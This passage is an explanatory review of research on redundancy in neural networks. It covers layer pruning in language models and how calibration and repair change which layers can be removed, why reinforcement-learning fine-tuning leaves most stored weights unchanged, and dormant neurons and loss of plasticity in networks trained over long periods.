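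Retraining restored only part of the lost arithmetic accuracy. With a quarter of the layers removed, accuracy on the one-token problems averaged 29% across three models. After retraining, Llama reached 50%, compared with 60% before pruning. Shrestha and colleagues also examined a public model that NVIDIA's researchers had made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Even after training on nearly 100 billion tokens, its arithmetic accuracy was 13%, compared with 58% for the original. Xu and colleagues' retrained half-depth model recovered most of its accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but those tests might not detect this kind of loss.

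These results do not show that the damage is permanent. Shrestha and colleagues limited most of their retraining to what one GPU could handle and do not claim that recovery is impossible. They note that the half-depth model's developers reported stronger results after further training that included mathematics and code.

Long reasoning seems especially vulnerable to layer pruning. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) tested two reasoning models with limits of 512 to 8,192 tokens on how much they could write before answering. The models normally do better with higher limits, but this benefit broke down once the researchers removed more than a very small number of layers. Generating several answers in parallel still helped somewhat. A layer that adds no new stage of reasoning for a single token may still be needed to get thousands of tokens right in a row.

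### How calibration and repair change the choice of layers

Engineers choose which layers to remove by measuring each layer's importance on a small set of calibration data. Kim and colleagues, whose pruned Llama model appeared in the first section, also removed nine of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. When they ranked the layers by their effect on ordinary web text, average perplexity rose from 16 to 32. When they ranked the layers by their effect on commonsense questions, it rose to about 54,000, meaning the model had almost completely lost the ability to predict text. Yet the two pruned models had nearly the same average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests, 54.7% and 53.3%, compared with 74.1% for the intact model.

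The two rankings also selected different layers. Calibrating on web text mostly removed neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the models, while calibrating on commonsense questions removed more scattered layers. Kim and colleagues changed the data and the scoring rule together, so they cannot say which caused the difference. The choice of calibration affected perplexity much more than the choice of search method did, but the two affected multiple-choice accuracy about equally.

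Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, found an even sharper conflict between tests. When they removed the layers that least affected the prediction of Wikipedia text, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B scored 24–28% on MMLU, about the level of guessing. Removing a quarter of the layers by *ShortGPT*'s criterion, which selects deeper ones, left scores of 67% and 68% but harmed prediction of Wikipedia text more. This fits the idea that deep layers refine probabilities, which matters more for predicting every word of a text than for choosing between four answers. Choosing between answers depended more on the middle layers.

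The same researchers tested about 53,000 pruned versions of four models to see how layers interact. They mostly removed layers in pairs and tried every combination of up to six pairs (four in the largest model). Apart from a few critical layers, usually near the input, removing two nearby pairs did more damage than the two separate removals combined. This extra damage faded as the distance between the pairs grew to about ten layers. The best way to remove eight or more layers was therefore to spread the removals out, and removing a single continuous block instead gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher.

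The extra damage from removing nearby layers together could mean that they can partly replace each other. It could also arise, as with pruned experts, if removing each layer pushed the residual stream in a similar direction. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

Su and colleagues reversed this result with a simple repair. They fitted a linear map so that the last layer before a gap also supplies an estimate of what the missing layers would have added. They merged the map into that layer's existing weights, so the repair doesn't make the model larger. One map replaces a whole run of layers, so it can make up for much of their combined effect. With this repair, the best layers to remove usually formed a single block, or a block and one shorter run.

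Without repair, removing the least damaging set of 12 layers from Llama-3.1-8B raised its perplexity from 14 to 84. Repairing that model lowered perplexity to 44, and choosing the layers with the repair taken into account lowered it further, to 35. Much of what the removed layers contributed on this text was thus a linear function of activity the model already had, which makes the layers partial duplicates. The remaining gap between 35 and 14 shows that they also did something the linear map used for the repair could not reproduce.

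### Network, architecture or test

The architecture explains why late layers so often look alike. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in seven families of protein models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of words. Some of these models learn by filling in hidden parts of a sequence rather than by predicting what comes next, so neither language nor next-token prediction is necessary for the pattern. In ESM3, however, the layers with the weakest effects were mainly at the beginning. In *DepthBench* (2026), three modified kinds of residual connection between layers kept deep layers distinct, while deep layers in the other designs became increasingly similar.

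Models with the same architecture can use their layers differently if they are trained differently. Kapl and colleagues started with a shallow model and repeatedly inserted copies of its middle layers until it reached full depth. This closely resembles gene duplication, since the copies were identical at first and then diverged.

On one reasoning task, a standard model with 1.7 billion parameters reached its final accuracy by layer 18. The models grown by copying layers during training kept improving up to the last layer, so their late layers were less dispensable. The better of the two growing methods raised accuracy on mathematical word problems from 13.8% to 18.6% without changing the loss on ordinary text. Copying also made the middle blocks more interchangeable, since swapping whole blocks of layers harmed the grown models less.

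Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* that layers in Llama, OLMo and Mistral models are similar mainly to their neighbours, while in Qwen models the similarity extends across much of the depth. They caution that two layers can process similar activity without performing the same function.

Layer redundancy therefore comes from both the architecture and the training, but whether a given layer is redundant also depends on the test used and on any repair after the layer is removed. The same middle layers can be nearly useless for predicting Wikipedia text and essential for an exam. Shrestha and colleagues found a few layers, early ones in Qwen and deeper ones in Llama, that they could remove individually with little effect on mathematics, code or summaries. These are the best candidates for idle layers, but Su and colleagues measured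 interactions between layers, so removing several together may do harm even if removing any one of them does not.

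## Training on rewards and human feedback

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on feedback about its behaviour. This stage can greatly improve the model's reasoning, yet it often leaves most of the stored weights unchanged. It therefore seems to adjust the structure left by pretraining rather than rebuild it, although the number of unchanged weights is weak evidence for this.

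### How rewards update a model

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, and a program or a second model trained on human judgements gives it a score, the reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model write several answers to each question and compares each score with the group's average. If two of four answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.5, so the correct answers become more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four get the same score, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

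The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on example answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses side by side:

supervised fine-tuning: −E[log π(y|x)], with y taken from the examples

reinforcement learning: −E[A(x, y) · log π(y|x)], with y written by the model

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, E is an average, and the advantage A measures how much better y scored than the model's other answers. A 500-token example answer supplies 500 targets, but a reward may supply only one number for the whole answer. Some related methods, such as DPO, skip the scoring and learn from pairs of better and worse answers, which are often written in advance.

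### Most stored weights stay the same

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten public models before and after training with seven algorithms, including GRPO and DPO. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) similarly reports that about 20% of weights changed by more than 0.00001 under reinforcement learning, compared with 93% under supervised fine-tuning.

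The changes were spread across nearly every weight matrix in similar proportions, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The same weights also tended to change in different runs. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model twice with different random seeds, each run changed about 37% of the weights. About 61% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, 59% of the weights changed by DPO also changed under the other algorithm, compared with 23% expected by chance.

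The researchers then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models were at least as accurate as the originals, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its final value in the original run. The other weights could therefore stay fixed in these runs without reducing accuracy.

Each update was sparse but nearly full-rank, with an average rank above 99% of the maximum in the four models tested. Rank counts the independent directions in a matrix, so the changes did not lie in a small subspace. But a sparse matrix can easily have high rank. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with non-zero numbers all along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank, although 99.9% of its entries are zero.

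*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows that counting the directions in a fine-tuning update reveals little. When Altaf counted directions with at least 1% of the strength of the strongest, a DPO update to a small Qwen model scored 97% of the maximum and pure noise scored 99.6%. Stable rank, a measure dominated by the strongest direction, was about an eighth as high for the update as for noise. The update had a few strong directions and many weak ones. Its shape was nearly the same when Altaf randomly swapped half of the preference labels, which left nothing to learn from them. The shape is therefore not a sign that the model has learned human preferences.

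### Small steps and rounding

One explanation for the unchanged weights is that rounding erases the changes. Models are commonly stored in bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits, so a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size usually disappears when the weight is stored. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the stored values did not change. Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate in a single step. The learning rate was 0.000003, far less than the change needed to alter the stored value of most weights. Higher learning rates would change more stored values, but rates above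 about 0.000005 made training unstable.

Rounding at each step cannot be the whole explanation, because many training systems keep a more precise copy of the weights in which small changes add up. If a weight of 0.02 moved by 0.000003 in the same direction for 400 steps, it would shift by 0.0012, many times the threshold. If each step went in a random direction, most of the movement would cancel out, leaving a shift of only about 0.00006. Many such weights would then round back to their original values.

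Gradients in reinforcement learning seem to change direction often. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared each new gradient with Adam's running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning but −0.007 in reinforcement learning, which means almost no agreement. Updates could therefore cancel out and leave many weights near their starting values, even though nearly all weights receive gradients.

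The most direct way to test whether rounding makes the updates sparse is to store the weights more precisely. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically, but their updates were no longer sparse. Good performance therefore did not depend on leaving most weights exactly unchanged.

### Whether the learning rate explains the contrast

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Path Not Taken* that a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 can miscount changes. For example, it would count a weight that grew by a tenth, from 0.00005 to 0.000055, as unchanged, even though the stored value had changed. They instead counted weights whose stored bfloat16 values were the same before and after training.

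| Original model | Unchanged after supervised fine-tuning | Unchanged after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.8% | 36–54% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.6% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 18.8% | 68.3% |

*In the first two rows, reinforcement learning followed the supervised fine-tuning. In the third, both started from the same model.*

The contrast remains under this stricter count, but the share of weights that reinforcement learning leaves unchanged can fall well below the range that Mukherjee and colleagues first reported. The lowest shares, 36% and 38%, came from unusually long training on varied tasks. The number of steps alone does not determine the share, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that it levelled off at around 80% in one run and was still 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero after 8,000 steps.

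Public models also differ in the learning rates used to train them. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, looked up the rates for the models in the original comparison. The median was 0.000005 for supervised fine-tuning, ten times the median of 0.0000005 for the reward and preference methods. Some of the apparent effect of rewards could therefore come from smaller training steps.

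The original researchers had proposed another cause, training on text the model already finds likely. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only 7% to 8% unchanged.

To separate the effect of the text's source from that of the learning rate, Piskorz and colleagues used distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one's next-token probabilities. The training text came from either the small model or the large one, with all other settings matched. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 85% to 90% of the weights moved by less than 0.000001. At five times that rate, only 52% to 60% did. Training on the small model's own text never produced sparser updates than training on the large model's. This is good evidence that the learning rate matters more than the source of the text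 in distillation, but the experiment did not use rewards and covered only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

The optimiser also affects how many weights change. Plain gradient descent, which lacks Adam's rescaling, matched or beat AdamW in most of the reinforcement-learning comparisons in *Do We Need Adam?*. It changed less than 0.5% of the weights, while AdamW changed 8% to 13%. Its updates also had much lower rank, about 25% of the maximum compared with 85% or more for AdamW. Most of the weights that AdamW changes therefore do not need to change for the model to perform as well.

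### Staying close to the original model

Reinforcement learning may also need only small changes because the model learns from answers it can already produce. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that learning from rewards of 0 and 1 leads to the always-correct solution closest to the original model in KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

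Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 30% and 10%, and wrong answers the rest of the time. The closest distribution that is always correct keeps the same three-to-one ratio, giving them 75% and 25%, with a KL divergence from the original of ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92. Training on examples that always use the rarer answer would instead push its probability toward 100%, where the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Both models would always be correct, but the second would be much further from the original.

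Experiments support this account of the outputs. At the same accuracy on a new task, models trained on rewards stayed closer to the original model and forgot less of their earlier abilities than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. On a small image task, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its examples were built to follow the correct distribution closest to the original model's.

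It is less clear that staying close makes the weight changes sparse. The 32-bit models performed the same without any sparsity. Many training runs also include an explicit penalty on the KL divergence, but removing it in the original experiments only lowered the share of unchanged weights from 69.8% to 68.8%. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) reports that training robot-control models with a limit on how far each update could move the model changed 15% of the weights, compared with 30% without one. However, the limited version used reinforcement learning and the other used supervised fine-tuning, so the limit was not the only difference.

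### The structure of the pretrained weights

Different runs change the same weights, and neither small steps nor closeness to the original model explains why. Zhu and colleagues attribute the overlap to the structure that pretraining leaves. In five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms, the changed weights formed similar stripes along the rows and columns of the matrices. The changes tended to fall on small weights and not on those that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions.

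To test whether the pretrained structure causes this pattern, the researchers rearranged two layers of a model without changing what it computed. They rotated some matrices and, in one of the layers, also reordered the attention heads. In these two layers, the positions that training changed then overlapped with those changed in an ordinary run only as much as chance would predict, while the overlap in the other layers stayed high.

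The arrangement of the pretrained weights therefore determines which positions change. But the test does not fully separate the effect of this arrangement from the effect of rounding, because rearranging a matrix also moves its small weights, and rounding hides fewer changes to small weights. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, as expected if rounding had hidden many small changes. They think rounding reveals an existing bias toward certain positions but does not cause it.

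Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, found a way to predict the useful weights before training. They measured how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own answers are to each weight. This sensitivity, called the Fisher information, is

F = E[(∂ log π(y|x) / ∂w)²],

and they prove that the expected gradient of w can be no larger than √F times a factor that depends on the training signal. Many weights have a low F because they affect all the likely next tokens alike. After "She drank a cup of", for example, a weight that raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally does not change which of them the model prefers.

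When the researchers trained only the 0.1% of weights with the highest F, a 1.7-billion-parameter model achieved 85% of the improvement on mathematics problems that full training gave. Training the top 5% achieved 99%. Random sets of the same size did much worse. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), by contrast, reports that random subsets can match full training, but that sparser ones need higher learning rates. Some weights are thus easier to train than others, but they are not the only ones that would work.

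Training runs can change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the updates of pairs of models trained by reinforcement learning and found them nearly perpendicular in every layer. The pretrained model seems to have more influence on which weights change than on how they change.

### A sparse update is not a sparse network

None of these findings shows that reinforcement learning removes redundancy. Update sparsity measures how many weights training left unchanged, and those weights still affect the network's output. Pruning tests whether the network can work with a weight set to zero. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.8, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.6, and training changes only the last, to 0.61. Three quarters of its weights are unchanged, but setting the 0.8 to zero could ruin the neuron's output.

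An unchanged weight can also take on a different role if the activity reaching it changes, and a small update can have a large effect. When Altaf added random changes to one model's weights, equal in size to a real update, the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 60% to 5%, while the weights' effective rank hardly changed.

Changes in behaviour are better evidence that training on rewards mostly adjusts what the model already has. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the next-token probabilities of a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training. Reinforcement learning changed them substantially at only a few positions in the text, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed them at many more. Training for long reasoning also leaves the share of effective layers roughly the same. A few altered weights could still change a circuit, as the short annealing stage at the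 end of pretraining appears to do. A direct test would be to prune the same model before and after reinforcement learning, or to disable the same attention heads in both versions and compare the self-repair.

### Dormant neurons in agents trained from scratch

Reinforcement learning can increase redundancy when a network learns from rewards alone, starting from random weights. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that learned to play Atari video games. They scored each neuron by its average activity relative to its layer:

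s = (average size of the neuron's activity) / (mean of this average over the layer).

A neuron is *dormant* if s is at or below a chosen threshold. For example, if a neuron's activity averages 0.1 in a layer where the mean is 2, its score is 0.05, so it is dormant at a threshold of 0.1.

The share of dormant neurons grew during training, and neurons that became dormant usually stayed dormant. Removing them did not harm the agents' play, so they were idle units in the sense used here. But networks with many dormant neurons were worse at learning new targets than freshly initialised networks.

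Changing targets appear to be the cause. An agent of this kind learns to predict future rewards, and it calculates its targets partly from its own predictions, which change as it learns. Sokar and colleagues reproduced the effect without rewards by repeatedly shuffling the labels while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The number of dormant neurons rose over time, whereas it fell when the labels stayed fixed. In the game-playing agents, dormancy increased even when the game data were fixed, because the targets still changed.

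Their remedy, ReDo, regularly gives dormant neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that a reset neuron doesn't affect the output until training changes its outgoing weights. Resetting reduced dormancy and improved the agents' scores, especially when the agents made many updates per step of play, which made dormancy worse without resets.

### Loss of plasticity

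A network that gradually becomes less able to learn has lost *plasticity*. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that this also happens in long supervised training. Networks learned a sequence of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two classes of ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Another experiment used handwritten digits whose pixels were rearranged for each new task. At one learning rate, up to a quarter of the units had stopped responding to any input after 800 tasks.

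Along with idle units, the networks developed larger weights and less varied activity in their layers. Penalising large weights eased the problem. The researchers' method, continual backpropagation, kept networks learning by constantly resetting a very small share of the least useful units.

These results seem to conflict with those from the addition networks, where idle neurons served as spare capacity for learning subtraction. The neurons may be idle in different ways. A neuron with small outgoing weights can still respond to inputs and receive a gradient, so training can bring it back into use. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on every input gets no gradient, so it stays idle unless its inputs change or it is reset. The penalty on large weights can likewise create idle neurons in one setting and preserve the ability to learn in another.

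In *Measure gradients, not activations!*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that low activity is a poor sign of lost learning ability in more complex networks. They instead identify inactive neurons by the size of their gradients. Resetting the neurons chosen this way improved learning in several simulated control tasks.

Language models are usually trained on rewards under very different conditions from game-playing agents. Training starts from pretrained weights, uses small learning rates and often stops after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. The increase in dormant neurons in game-playing agents therefore does not show that the same happens in language models, but much longer training on changing tasks would make it more likely.
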